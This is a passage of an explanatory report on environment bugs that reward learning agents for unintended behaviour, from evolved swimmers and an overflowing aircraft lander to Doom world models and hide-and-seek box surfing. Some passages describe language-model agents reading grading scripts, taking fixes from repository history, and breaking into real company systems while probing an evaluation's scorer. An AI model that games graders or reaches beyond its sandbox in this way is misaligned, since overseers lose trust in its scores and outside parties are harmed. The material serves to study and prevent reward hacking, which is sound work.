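# Environment bugs that reward AI agents for unintended behaviour

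## What an environment defect is and how learning finds it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, then receives an observation of what happened and a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Its environment is everything it acts on and everything that scores it. People write environments as software, and software has bugs. An environment defect is a difference between the environment its designers built and the one they meant to build. If a defect gives the agent an unintended way to earn reward, training can make that the agent's main source of reward. The agent then scores highly without learning the skill the designers wanted. Documented cases range from simulated walking creatures to language models that write software.

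### A robot, a wall and a door

Suppose a team wants a simulated robot to learn to cross a room. A wall ten centimetres thick divides the room, with a door at one end, and a line on the far side marks the goal. The team needs:

- a simulator, which computes where the robot will be a fiftieth of a second from now, given its present position and what its motors do;
- a reset procedure, which puts the robot back at the start and undoes whatever the last attempt changed;
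- a harness, the software around the task, which starts attempts, passes actions and observations back and forth and collects scores. One part of it, the grader, pays one point if the robot crosses the line.

A run, also called an episode in the research literature, is one attempt from reset to end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface for such environments, with two main functions. "Reset" sets the starting state. "Step" takes an action, moves the simulation forward and returns the next observation and the reward, but neither function passes the designers' purpose to the agent.

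The defect is that the simulator checks for contact between the robot and the wall only once per step. At ten metres a second, the robot travels twenty centimetres between checks, twice the thickness of the wall. It can therefore be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next without the simulator registering contact. The team meant the door to be the only way through, but the robot can also go through the wall.

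### The intended task and the built one

We can describe the intended task with a transition rule P and a reward R. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The finished software implements its own versions, P′ and R′. In the example, R′ equals R because the grader works exactly as the team intended. P′ differs from P only in the few states where the robot is close to the wall and moving fast. A faulty reset fits the same notation if we treat the reset as a transition from the last state of one run to the first state of the next.

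A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of rewards over a run,

J(π; P, R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers want a policy with a high J(π; P, R). Training can only measure and raise J(π; P′, R′). Let Δ(π) stand for the second quantity minus the first, that is, for what the defect adds to a policy's return. Training then favours an exploiting policy e over an honest policy h whenever

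Δ(e) − Δ(h) > J(h; P, R) − J(e; P, R).

The exploit earns more than the intended behaviour when the defect adds more return than the agent loses by neglecting the task. Suppose a robot needs 200 steps to reach its goal by the door and 50 through the wall, with γ at 0.99. The door route earns about 0.13. The wall route earns about 0.61 in the built environment. It would earn nothing in the intended one, where the robot hits the wall, but the learner has no access to that information.

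Δ is zero for a policy that never visits the states where the two environments differ. Defects that lower the agent's reward do not last in its behaviour either, since training steers away from them, so the errors that remain are those in the agent's favour. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, work out a version of this selection effect, which they call simulation optimisation bias. They consider a simulator whose parameters, such as masses and friction, are uncertain, and prove that the best return found in simulation overstates, on average, the best return truly available, even when the errors themselves are unbiased. For example, suppose two gaits are each truly worth 10 points, and a simulator independently overstates or understates each by one point with equal probability. The higher of the two simulated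 scores averages 10.5. With ten gaits, the highest score averages almost 11. The theorem does not strictly cover bugs, which are fixed errors rather than random ones, but picking the maximum still favours errors that overstate the return.

A simulator can be accurate on average and still be a bad place to train an agent. A wrong transition that is rare in the data barely changes the average error, but a policy can use it on every run. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) criticises the usual practice of fitting a learned simulator by minimising its one-step prediction error, and proposes checking whether a policy could exploit each transition. The paper says reinforcement learning will "inevitably" discover the tiniest inaccuracies, which seems too strong, because an agent learns nothing from a defect that it never encounters in any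 run.

### Why training finds rare bugs

Training involves so many runs, though, that agents run into most defects before long. If a glitch turns up by chance once in 100,000 runs, a tester who watches 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a million training runs, it would turn up about ten times on average, and the chance of it turning up at least once is above 99.99%.

When a glitch produces an unusually high reward, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely, whereas a tester would report a bug. The glitch then appears slightly more often in the next batch of runs, which gives the algorithm more examples to learn from. If each update doubled the odds, seventeen updates would take the behaviour from one run in 100,000 to more than half of all runs. Real training is less steady. With a thousand runs per update, ninety-nine updates in a hundred would at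 first contain no instance of the glitch, and the effect of a single instance may be too small to last. Learning is therefore slow and depends on chance until the behaviour is common enough to appear in most batches.

Measurements on small language models are consistent with this. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems 325 times, in environments with one of two known loopholes, and recorded more than 19.3 million runs. They defined the onset of reward hacking (gaining high reward without doing the intended task) as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled runs show it. Onset came earlier with more runs per problem. It also varied with the random seed when the training recipe stayed the same. Predicting the median onset of five trainings from five others gave an average error of about 24%. Some models that hacked more before training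 took longer to reach onset, so the initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict it.

The starting rate still has some effect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed of number puzzles, models learned first from worked demonstrations and then from reward. Hacking in just 5% of the demonstrations was enough for most of the models to develop reward hacking during the second stage, and larger shares made it emerge sooner. Both studies used small models and loopholes already known to the researchers, so their timings are weak evidence of how long an unknown bug would take to surface in a large training effort.

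### With and without understanding

An agent can exploit a bug without knowing that it is one. The clearest evidence comes from artificial evolution, which copies candidate designs with random changes, keeps the ones that score best, and has no model of the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, has a category called "unintended debugging" for cases where such searches amplified minor flaws in simulated physics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, says that when an agent triggers a memory error in its own reward function, the error is, from the agent's point of view, "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". It also predicts that workable hacks will become more likely as agents and their available strategies grow more complex.

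A language-model agent doesn't have to rely on random trial to find a defect. It already knows about test files, exit codes and version control, and it can read the harness's files if the harness leaves them readable. Suppose an exploit takes ten particular actions in a row, with twenty to choose from each time. Random trial would hit that sequence about once in ten trillion attempts, but an agent that reads the grading script may produce it on the first. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates agents that are asked to work out a software fix from the code but instead recover the correct fix from the environment, for instance from later history left in the repository.

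Reinforcement then strengthens such a shortcut, just as it strengthens the use of a physics glitch. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which reinforcement learning had shaped more heavily. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is consistent with this mechanism. Designers of training environments have learned to use this tendency to find defects. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of language-model agents, includes the lesson that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of fault first showed up in the agents' runs rather than in code review.

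The question of whether an agent meant to cheat often has no answer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weaker model may trigger a logic bug by accident. In this report, "exploit" therefore means any behaviour that gains reward through an environment defect, intended or not.

### Classes of defect

Defects differ in which part of the environment is at fault and in what the agent stands to gain.

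| Class | Part at fault | What goes wrong | What the agent can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Simulator | Rounding, overflow or a coarse time step gives impossible values | Free speed or energy, or a penalty that comes out as zero |
| Collision | Simulator | Bodies overlap, pass through each other or gain energy on contact | A way past an obstacle |
| Misread state | Harness | The code around a game or program takes one state for another | Reward for something that did not happen |
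| Stale state | Simulator, harness or grader | A computation reads leftover data as if it were current | Credit for a result the agent never computed |
| Race condition | Any two parts that run at once | The outcome depends on which operation finishes first | A score for unfinished work |
| Incomplete rollback | Reset procedure | Part of the environment stays at a later point in its history | A view of the solution |
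| Leakage between runs | Reset procedure or harness | Information or changes from one run reach another | Answers or advantages from earlier attempts |
| Global-state pollution | Grader | The agent changes files, settings or program objects that the grader also uses | A pass regardless of the work |

The classes overlap. The robot passing through the wall is a collision error with a numerical cause, and an incomplete rollback can cause one run to leak into the next.

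### A badly chosen reward is a different fault

OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its score averaged 20% higher than that of human players.

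The game worked as built, and the researchers had meant to use its score, so in the notation above, P′ equals P and R′ equals R. But R was a poor stand-in for winning the race. Checking the code against its specification could not have revealed this fault, though it would reveal the hole in the robot's wall.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking using two reward functions, a true one and an imperfect proxy. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. This definition covers both a badly chosen proxy and a bug in the grader. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently meet this condition only if one of them is constant. The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists, but it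 does not establish whether training will reach it, because a real agent explores only a small part of that set.

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) classify cases by how they are fixed. The reward was at fault if the fix generally means changing what the agent is rewarded for, and the environment was at fault if it means removing a bug or enforcing a constraint that the designers had left implicit. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because reward and environment specify a task jointly. In CoastRunners, for example, the obvious fix is to reward finishing the race. But they point out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon, and moving the targets would be a change to the environment. Designers sometimes change both the reward and the environment, as happened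 in a hide-and-seek experiment when agents fled the playing area.

So the test is more reliable for classifying repairs than faults, and a designer may choose a repair for convenience. In this case, it is more reliable to ask what the designers meant to build. The reappearing targets were part of the game the researchers had chosen to use, so CoastRunners is a reward problem regardless of how one fixes it.

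### Whether simulator bugs matter outside simulators

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), argues that simulator bugs are relevant to agents deployed in the real world, because those agents also depend on their designers' assumptions. It describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The essay attributes this to "a failure of abstraction", in which the designers assumed something false about the physics and the robot's behaviour came to depend on that error. Similarly, a team that builds an agent to optimise traffic may assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, probably because the possibility did not occur to them. The essay expects more such mistakes as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

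The argument is convincing that exploitable gaps exist, but weaker on how easily an agent would find them. Trial and error found the sliding gait because a simulator can be reset endlessly, but a city's traffic can't be reset. This objection is weaker for agents that can read code and probe a computer system within a single run. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Deng and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to doubt that designers can fix every loophole in advance.

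## Numerical errors in simulated physics: evolved swimmers, an aircraft lander and a learned copy of Doom

The robot in the earlier example got through the wall because its simulator checked for contact only once per time step. Time steps also cause errors when nothing collides. A real limb changes speed and position continuously, but a simulator calculates them only at intervals of perhaps a hundredth of a second and has to estimate what happens in between. The simplest method, explicit Euler integration, assumes that velocity and force stay constant throughout each step. The result is slightly wrong on almost every step, and how much this matters depends on whether the errors cancel out or add up.

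### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. When he selected for swimming, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but let errors accumulate in fast motion, and these errors gave the twitching creatures "free energy".

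A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, which measures how fast it swings back and forth. At ω = 1 a full swing takes about 6.3 seconds, and at ω = 10 about 0.63 seconds. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, and the energy per unit of mass,

E = ½v² + ½ω²x²,

should never change. With a time step of h, explicit Euler computes

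x_new = x + hv
v_new = v − hω²x.

If we put these new values into the formula for energy, the terms containing xv cancel, and what remains is

E_new = (1 + h²ω²)E.

The factor is greater than 1 whatever the weight's position and velocity, so the errors never cancel. Each step moves the weight in a straight line along the tangent to its curved path, which always takes it outside the curve.

The semi-implicit version of the method differs only in using the new velocity, instead of the old one, to find the new position: x_new = x + hv_new. The quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv then stays exactly constant, which keeps the energy close to its starting value. The table compares the two methods over ten simulated seconds, for a weight released from rest.

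| Method | Step h (s) | ω | Number of steps | Energy relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 times |
| Explicit Euler | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | about 21,000 times |
| Explicit Euler | 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.7 times |
| Explicit Euler | 0.0001 | 10 | 100,000 | 1.1 times |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | between 0.95 and 1.05 times |

Over a time T, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by roughly exp(hω²T) when the steps are small. Doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent, which is why fast twitching helps the creatures. The formula also suggests why they twitched small parts. For a spring of stiffness k and a weight of mass m, ω² equals k/m, so a part with a tenth of the mass has ten times the exponent. Sims would have seen little sign of the error in slow swimming, since a 10% energy gain over ten seconds is easily lost to drag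 from the water.

Unlike a free spring, a swimming creature is driven by its joints and slowed by the water, so the actual gains would have been different. But the error still favoured rapid oscillation, so creatures that twitched went faster and left more offspring.

Smaller steps reduce the gain without removing it, and ten times as many steps take about ten times as much computing. The semi-implicit method takes almost no extra computing, but it becomes unstable once hω exceeds 2, which at a step of 0.01 seconds means about 32 swings a second. A designer who relies on it still has to limit how fast the agent can shake its limbs. After Sims patched the faults in his simulator, his creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the intended physics.

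Sometimes the agent can influence the simulator's time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so large that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The erroneous force that pushed the cells back out made the robots drift. Among other repairs, the researchers raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its step.

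### An aircraft lander and a force too large to store

Computers usually store a number in a fixed amount of memory, so each number format has a largest value, and a calculation overflows when its result exceeds that value. Robert Feldt encountered this problem while evolving programs to stop landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program adjusts the brake pressure on two drums attached to the cable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* dates the episode to 1997. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were producing forces so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes treated the result as zero.

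In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) scored these programs by penalising failures on four criteria, so a perfect program scored zero. The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or more than 2.8g on the pilot, and without exceeding its structural limit. A force recorded as zero would therefore look ideal on every criterion except stopping distance.

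Suppose a simulator stores force in newtons as an unsigned 32-bit whole number, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Adding 1 to the maximum gives 0, much as an old car's odometer goes from 999,999 back to 000,000, because the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³². A force of 4,294,967,296 newtons is about 12,000 times the cable's limit and would subject a 25-tonne aircraft to roughly 17,500g, but the simulator would store it as zero. It would store a force 100,000 newtons greater as 100,000 newtons, which is well within the limit.

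Feldt's case may have worked differently. The anecdote's heading calls it a floating-point overflow, but its text describes numbers that roll over to zero, as whole numbers do. In standard floating-point formats, which store a number as digits and an exponent, a result that is too large becomes "infinity" instead of rolling over. Infinity exceeds any limit, so it should bring a penalty. But subtracting infinity from infinity gives a special value called "not a number", which never tests as greater than a limit. A grader that penalises only forces above the limit would therefore not penalise it.

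The huge force presumably still stopped the simulated aircraft, and only the value used for scoring was zero. If the overflow had switched off the brakes, there would also have been no force on the cable, but the aircraft would have run past 335 metres and the program would have been penalised.

Feldt's published experiment tested whether programs evolved under different settings would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote could mask individual failures. He evolved all 80 programs in the same simulator and warned that the evaluation environment was "a single point of failure". A vote can't correct an exploit that every program has learned. The best published program failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,299. Failure rates this high suggest that Feldt had fixed the overflow before these runs.

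### A cheetah that cartwheeled until the simulator failed

HalfCheetah is a standard reinforcement learning test that runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. An agent controls a simulated animal and earns reward for running forward as fast as it can. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on HalfCheetah with an algorithm called PETS, which trains several neural networks to predict how the animal will move. It uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, then acts on the best one it finds.

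Researchers usually choose PETS's many settings by hand, such as how fast the networks learn and how far ahead the planner looks. Zhang and colleagues automated the choice. One of their methods, population-based training, trains many agents at once, regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, and slightly changes the copies' settings.

The researchers expected agents to learn to walk and then run, but some learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster. When population-based training adjusted the settings for the prediction networks, its five best agents averaged about 50,000 points. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so if we treat the reward at each step as speed in metres per second, they averaged about 50 metres a second, or 180 kilometres an hour. In a separate experiment on the planner's settings, most agents from two other search methods finished with around 10,000 points.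 Overall, the best automatic settings gave about ten times the final score of the hand-tuned ones.

Some agents went so fast that MuJoCo stopped with an overflow error. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a shorter account of the same work, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that the agents found a way to turn a stumble into a cartwheel, then chained cartwheels together and gained speed until the simulation broke down. The paper reproduces the warning, "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC", where "Nan" means "not a number" and QACC is MuJoCo's list of accelerations.

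The cartwheel and the overflow are separate problems. The designers rewarded speed rather than running, so a cartwheel that obeyed the simulated physics would be a reward problem, like the boat in CoastRunners. Zhang and colleagues also report an environment bug that lets forward speed grow towards infinity. As far as their account goes, the overflow itself earned no reward. It ended the training of any agent that reached it, whereas the overflow in Feldt's lander produced a perfect score. The researchers stopped plotting a population's scores once a third of its members had overflowed, so cartwheeling might be able to earn more than 50,000.

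Whether agents found the cartwheel depended on how the search treated temporary setbacks. One variant of population-based training returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their scores dropped. This reliably produced fast runners but removed stumbling agents before they could learn to roll. Ordinary population-based training let some of them continue, then copied the successful ones along with the data they had collected. Without that data, scores in the prediction-network experiment fell by about 75%. Chance also mattered, because when Zhang and colleagues reran the best settings from each method with new random seeds, methods that keep their settings fixed overtook population-based training on this task.

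Lambert and colleagues present the result partly as a success, since it shows how much better an existing algorithm could perform. They also acknowledge that years of competition on MuJoCo scores have left research open to gaming, and they call for new tests. Nathan Lambert is more worried in his Interconnects essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, where he argues that researchers' pride in a surprising solution can hide how hard such a system is to deploy. He thinks the gap between simulation and reality protects physical robots from some of the worst exploits, but he expects less protection in software, where the agent trains in the same kind of world it will act in.

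The second view seems the better way to interpret the score. Fifty thousand points is strong evidence that automatic tuning helps an agent find high reward in MuJoCo, but very weak evidence that it would help a robot run. Even the simulator's version can affect results. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier study that also used PETS on the cheetah, gives the exact MuJoCo version because the researchers had found that the version made a significant difference when they tried to replicate other papers.

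### Fireballs that never formed

A simulator can be a neural network, called a world model, that is trained on recordings to predict what will happen next. Its predictions are wrong in places, and because nobody writes its physics by hand, there is no faulty line of code to repair.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a learned simulation of a task in the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters at the far end of a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 runs of an agent moving at random and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They could then train an agent using only these predictions and test it in the real game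 afterwards.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the model from shooting during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The prediction network was trained only on random play, which rarely includes the movements a trained agent makes, so its predictions were unreliable in the situations those movements led to. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), gives the same explanation.

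The agent also received the prediction network's internal state as part of its input, because this state carries useful information about what is likely to happen next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player the game engine's whole memory instead of just the picture on the screen. This access made it easier for the agent to find movements that steered the predictions.

Their main defence was to make the model more random. The network predicts a mixture of several possible futures, each with a probability, and the simulation draws one at every step. A temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draw is. In the usual method, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ), and the random variation around each possible future grows with τ.

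Suppose the network gives a 10% chance that a fireball forms. At τ = 1 the chance stays at 10%. At τ = 0.5 it falls to about 1.2%, and at τ = 0.1 to about three in ten billion. At τ = 1.3 it rises to almost 16%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 runs. The figures after ± show the spread, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

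| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Model minus real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

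At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random movement in Doom. At 0.1, this was hardly an exploit by the agent, because the monsters failed to shoot no matter what it did. A policy that stood still would have survived as well as one that dodged, so training didn't favour dodging and the agent didn't learn it.

Exploits that depend on the agent's own movements work only if the model responds predictably. If an agent has to suppress 50 fireballs in a row and its trick works 99% of the time, it gets through all 50 in about 60% of runs. If added randomness cuts the trick's success rate to 90%, that falls to about 0.5% of runs. Randomness affects ordinary dodging less, because an agent that watches a fireball can react to wherever it goes.

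Randomness also makes the task harder for agents that don't exploit the model's errors. Raising τ from 1.15 to 1.3 lowered the average score in the real game from 1,092 to 753, although the results were more consistent. Scores in the model fall steadily as τ rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the agents in the real game to find the best temperature. The table doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training at each temperature, so the peak at 1.15 may be less precise than it looks.

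### Later work on learned models

In their 2026 collection, Dharna and colleagues group the Doom case with agents that broke the intended constraints of their environment, rather than with those that gamed a badly chosen reward. That fits the definitions used here, because survival was the right thing to reward and the error was in the model's fireballs.

Researchers who train agents on learned models have mostly tried to limit how far an agent can rely on a wrong prediction. One approach, used by PETS, is to train several networks and compare or average their predictions. If five networks have learned from the same game and only one predicts that a fireball will vanish, averaging gives the trick a fifth of the credit it would get from that network alone. The networks also tend to disagree where they have little data, so disagreement is a sign that a plan has reached unfamiliar situations.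 Ha and Schmidhuber had already noted that uncertainty estimates help but don't fully solve the problem. Networks trained on the same recordings can also all make the same mistake.

Another approach is to predict only a short way ahead, because errors compound. If a model goes wrong on one step in a hundred, a ten-step prediction stays right about 90% of the time, but a 300-step one only about 5%. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* lists short planning horizons as one way to build prior knowledge into a controller, along with penalties for unreasonable control sequences, such as very abrupt changes. Such a penalty would also have made twitching less rewarding for Sims's swimmers. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best fixed horizons were between 20 and 40 steps. When the search could change the horizon during training,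 it tended to grow later on, perhaps because the predictions had become more reliable.

A model can also learn from the agent's mistakes. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent plays in the real environment, the model trains on the new recordings, and the agent then trains in the improved model. If the agent expected fireballs to vanish, the recordings would soon include fireballs that don't. PETS similarly adds data from each trial and retrains its networks.

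These methods correct the model to match the environment that supplies the data, including any defects in that environment. PETS combined several networks with limited planning and regular retraining, but its agents still cartwheeled until MuJoCo overflowed. The predictions behind this behaviour may have been correct, because cartwheeling did earn more reward in MuJoCo.

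## Collision and contact errors: clapping creatures and hide-and-seek

When Karl Sims selected his virtual creatures for jumping instead of swimming, they evolved to exploit another fault in his simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that a creature could knock corners of two of its own body parts together, in something like a clap, and trigger an error that threw it into the air. The jumpers gained energy from the way the simulator handled contact, not from the way it calculated motion, as the swimmers had.

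### How a physics engine handles contact

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates how bodies move. A simple one moves every body a short distance as if nothing were in the way, then checks which bodies now overlap. It usually begins with a quick test that draws a box around each body and discards pairs whose boxes don't touch. For the remaining pairs, it compares the exact shapes to find how deeply they overlap and which direction would separate them soonest.

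The engine then has to push them apart. The simplest method treats the overlap as a compressed spring, with a force F = kd, where d is the depth and k is a stiffness that the designer chooses. If k is 10,000 newtons per metre, a 10-kilogram box resting on the floor sinks in by about a centimetre, the depth at which the spring carries its weight. Raising k to a million reduces this to a tenth of a millimetre. But the box would then bounce so quickly that even the semi-implicit Euler method would be unstable with steps of 0.01 seconds. Designers therefore tend to accept some overlap. MuJoCo uses a more sophisticated method that solves for all the contact forces together, but its contacts are also soft, so bodies that press on each other overlap slightly by design.

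The engine can miss a collision altogether. The robot in the first example passed through a ten-centimetre wall by moving further than the wall's thickness between checks, which is enough if the robot is small enough to treat as a point. A longer body is harder to miss. If L is its length and w is the thickness of the wall, the two overlap while the body travels a distance of w + L, so it can pass unnoticed only if

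vh > w + L,

where v is its speed and h the time between checks. With checks every 0.01 seconds and a ten-centimetre wall, a point can get through at just over 10 metres a second, but a body 40 centimetres long needs more than 50.

An engine can push a body through a wall even when it detects the collision. If the middle of the body has passed the middle of the wall, the shortest way out is on the far side, and an engine that takes the shortest way will push the body through. For the 40-centimetre body, this becomes possible at 25 metres a second. Some engines prevent missed collisions by testing the whole path a body sweeps out between checks, which takes more computing. That doesn't help when something pushes a body slowly but very hard into a soft wall.

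Deep overlap can also create energy. A spring compressed to depth d stores ½kd², which normally comes from the motion of the body that compressed it. But a body that jumps from outside a surface to ten centimetres inside it in one step meets no resistance on the way. In the example above, the spring then holds 50 joules that did not come from the body's motion, enough to throw the 10-kilogram box half a metre into the air. Doubling the depth quadruples the energy. The body may also skip part of the push on its way out, so some bounces gain energy and others lose it. An agent that can control its timing can learn to repeat the bounces that gain energy.

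### Creatures that jumped and robots that climbed walls

Corners are difficult for collision code because, when two of them meet, a tiny change in position can switch the shortest way to separate them from upwards to sideways. Two flat faces have an obvious direction of separation. A wrong direction can't fully explain why Sims's creatures jumped, because equal and opposite forces between a creature's parts don't move its centre of mass. Either one of the parts was also pressing on the ground, as a leg does in a real jump, or the faulty code pushed the two parts with unequal forces. Sims patched the error.

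Nick Cheney's soft robots gained the same kind of free energy when their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. One of his fixes was to increase the damping on contact with the ground, which takes energy out of the rebound.

A contact bug can also let agents take a route the designers didn't intend. In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players train evolving robots and can build walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, which the team had to fix before the robots would learn to go around.

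Implausible jumps can also occur without a contact error. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, scored creatures by how far their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping at all. They had grown into tall poles with a heavy head, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. This obeyed the simulated physics, so the fault was in the reward. The score looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creatures.

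### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

The best-known contact exploits come from a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps, and walls whose layout changed from run to run. The agents were round bodies that could move, turn and grab nearby objects. They could also lock an object in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

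A run lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team earned any reward during that period. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using boxes or ramps, but training against each other gave the agents a reason to use them.

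| Strategy | Team | Approximate number of runs before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building shelters out of boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into the shelters | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on boxes ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million |
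| Locking the boxes before building a shelter | Hiders | Some time after box surfing |

Baker and colleagues found that their standard agents took 132.3 million runs, or 34 hours, to learn to lock the ramps away. At that rate, 380 million runs would take about four days. The researchers had expected the ramp defence to be the last new strategy, and they would not have seen box surfing if they had stopped training there.

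A simpler arena would also have hidden the surfing defect. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, at most the first four strategies appeared. Seekers have little reason to surf until hiders have built a shelter and locked the ramps away from it, so the defect became useful only after both teams were fairly good at the game.

### Hiders that ran away

In early versions, the arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders always won by using their head start to grab a wall, then backing away from the seekers forever while keeping the wall between them. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes the same behaviour with a box instead of a wall, and says hiders learned it only in rare cases. Both accounts could be true if the strategy was hard to discover but unbeatable once learned.

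The contact physics worked correctly here, but the designers had assumed a boundary that they had not built. They added a penalty of 10 points for agents that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square and, according to Dharna and colleagues, also added walls. The penalty presumably applied at every step an agent spent outside. Being hidden instead of seen is worth 2 points a step, so an agent could recover a one-time penalty of 10 in five steps, but a penalty of 10 at every step makes leaving a clear loss.

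In some of the simplified arenas, hiders kept running and used boxes as movable shields even with the penalty in place. Baker and colleagues treat this as a legitimate strategy, though less sophisticated than building a shelter.

### Seekers that surfed on boxes

To surf, a seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps and climbed the ramp onto the box. It then grabbed the box beneath it, rode it to the hiders' shelter and jumped in. A person standing on a box can't move it this way without something else to push against, because pushing the box forwards with their feet pushes them backwards equally hard.

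The agents' movement action applied a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent was touching the ground, without an equal and opposite force on anything else. If an agent of mass m holds a box of mass M and pushes itself with force F, the two accelerate together at (F − f)/(m + M), where f is the friction between the box and the floor. With ordinary feet, F would cancel out and the box would stay still.

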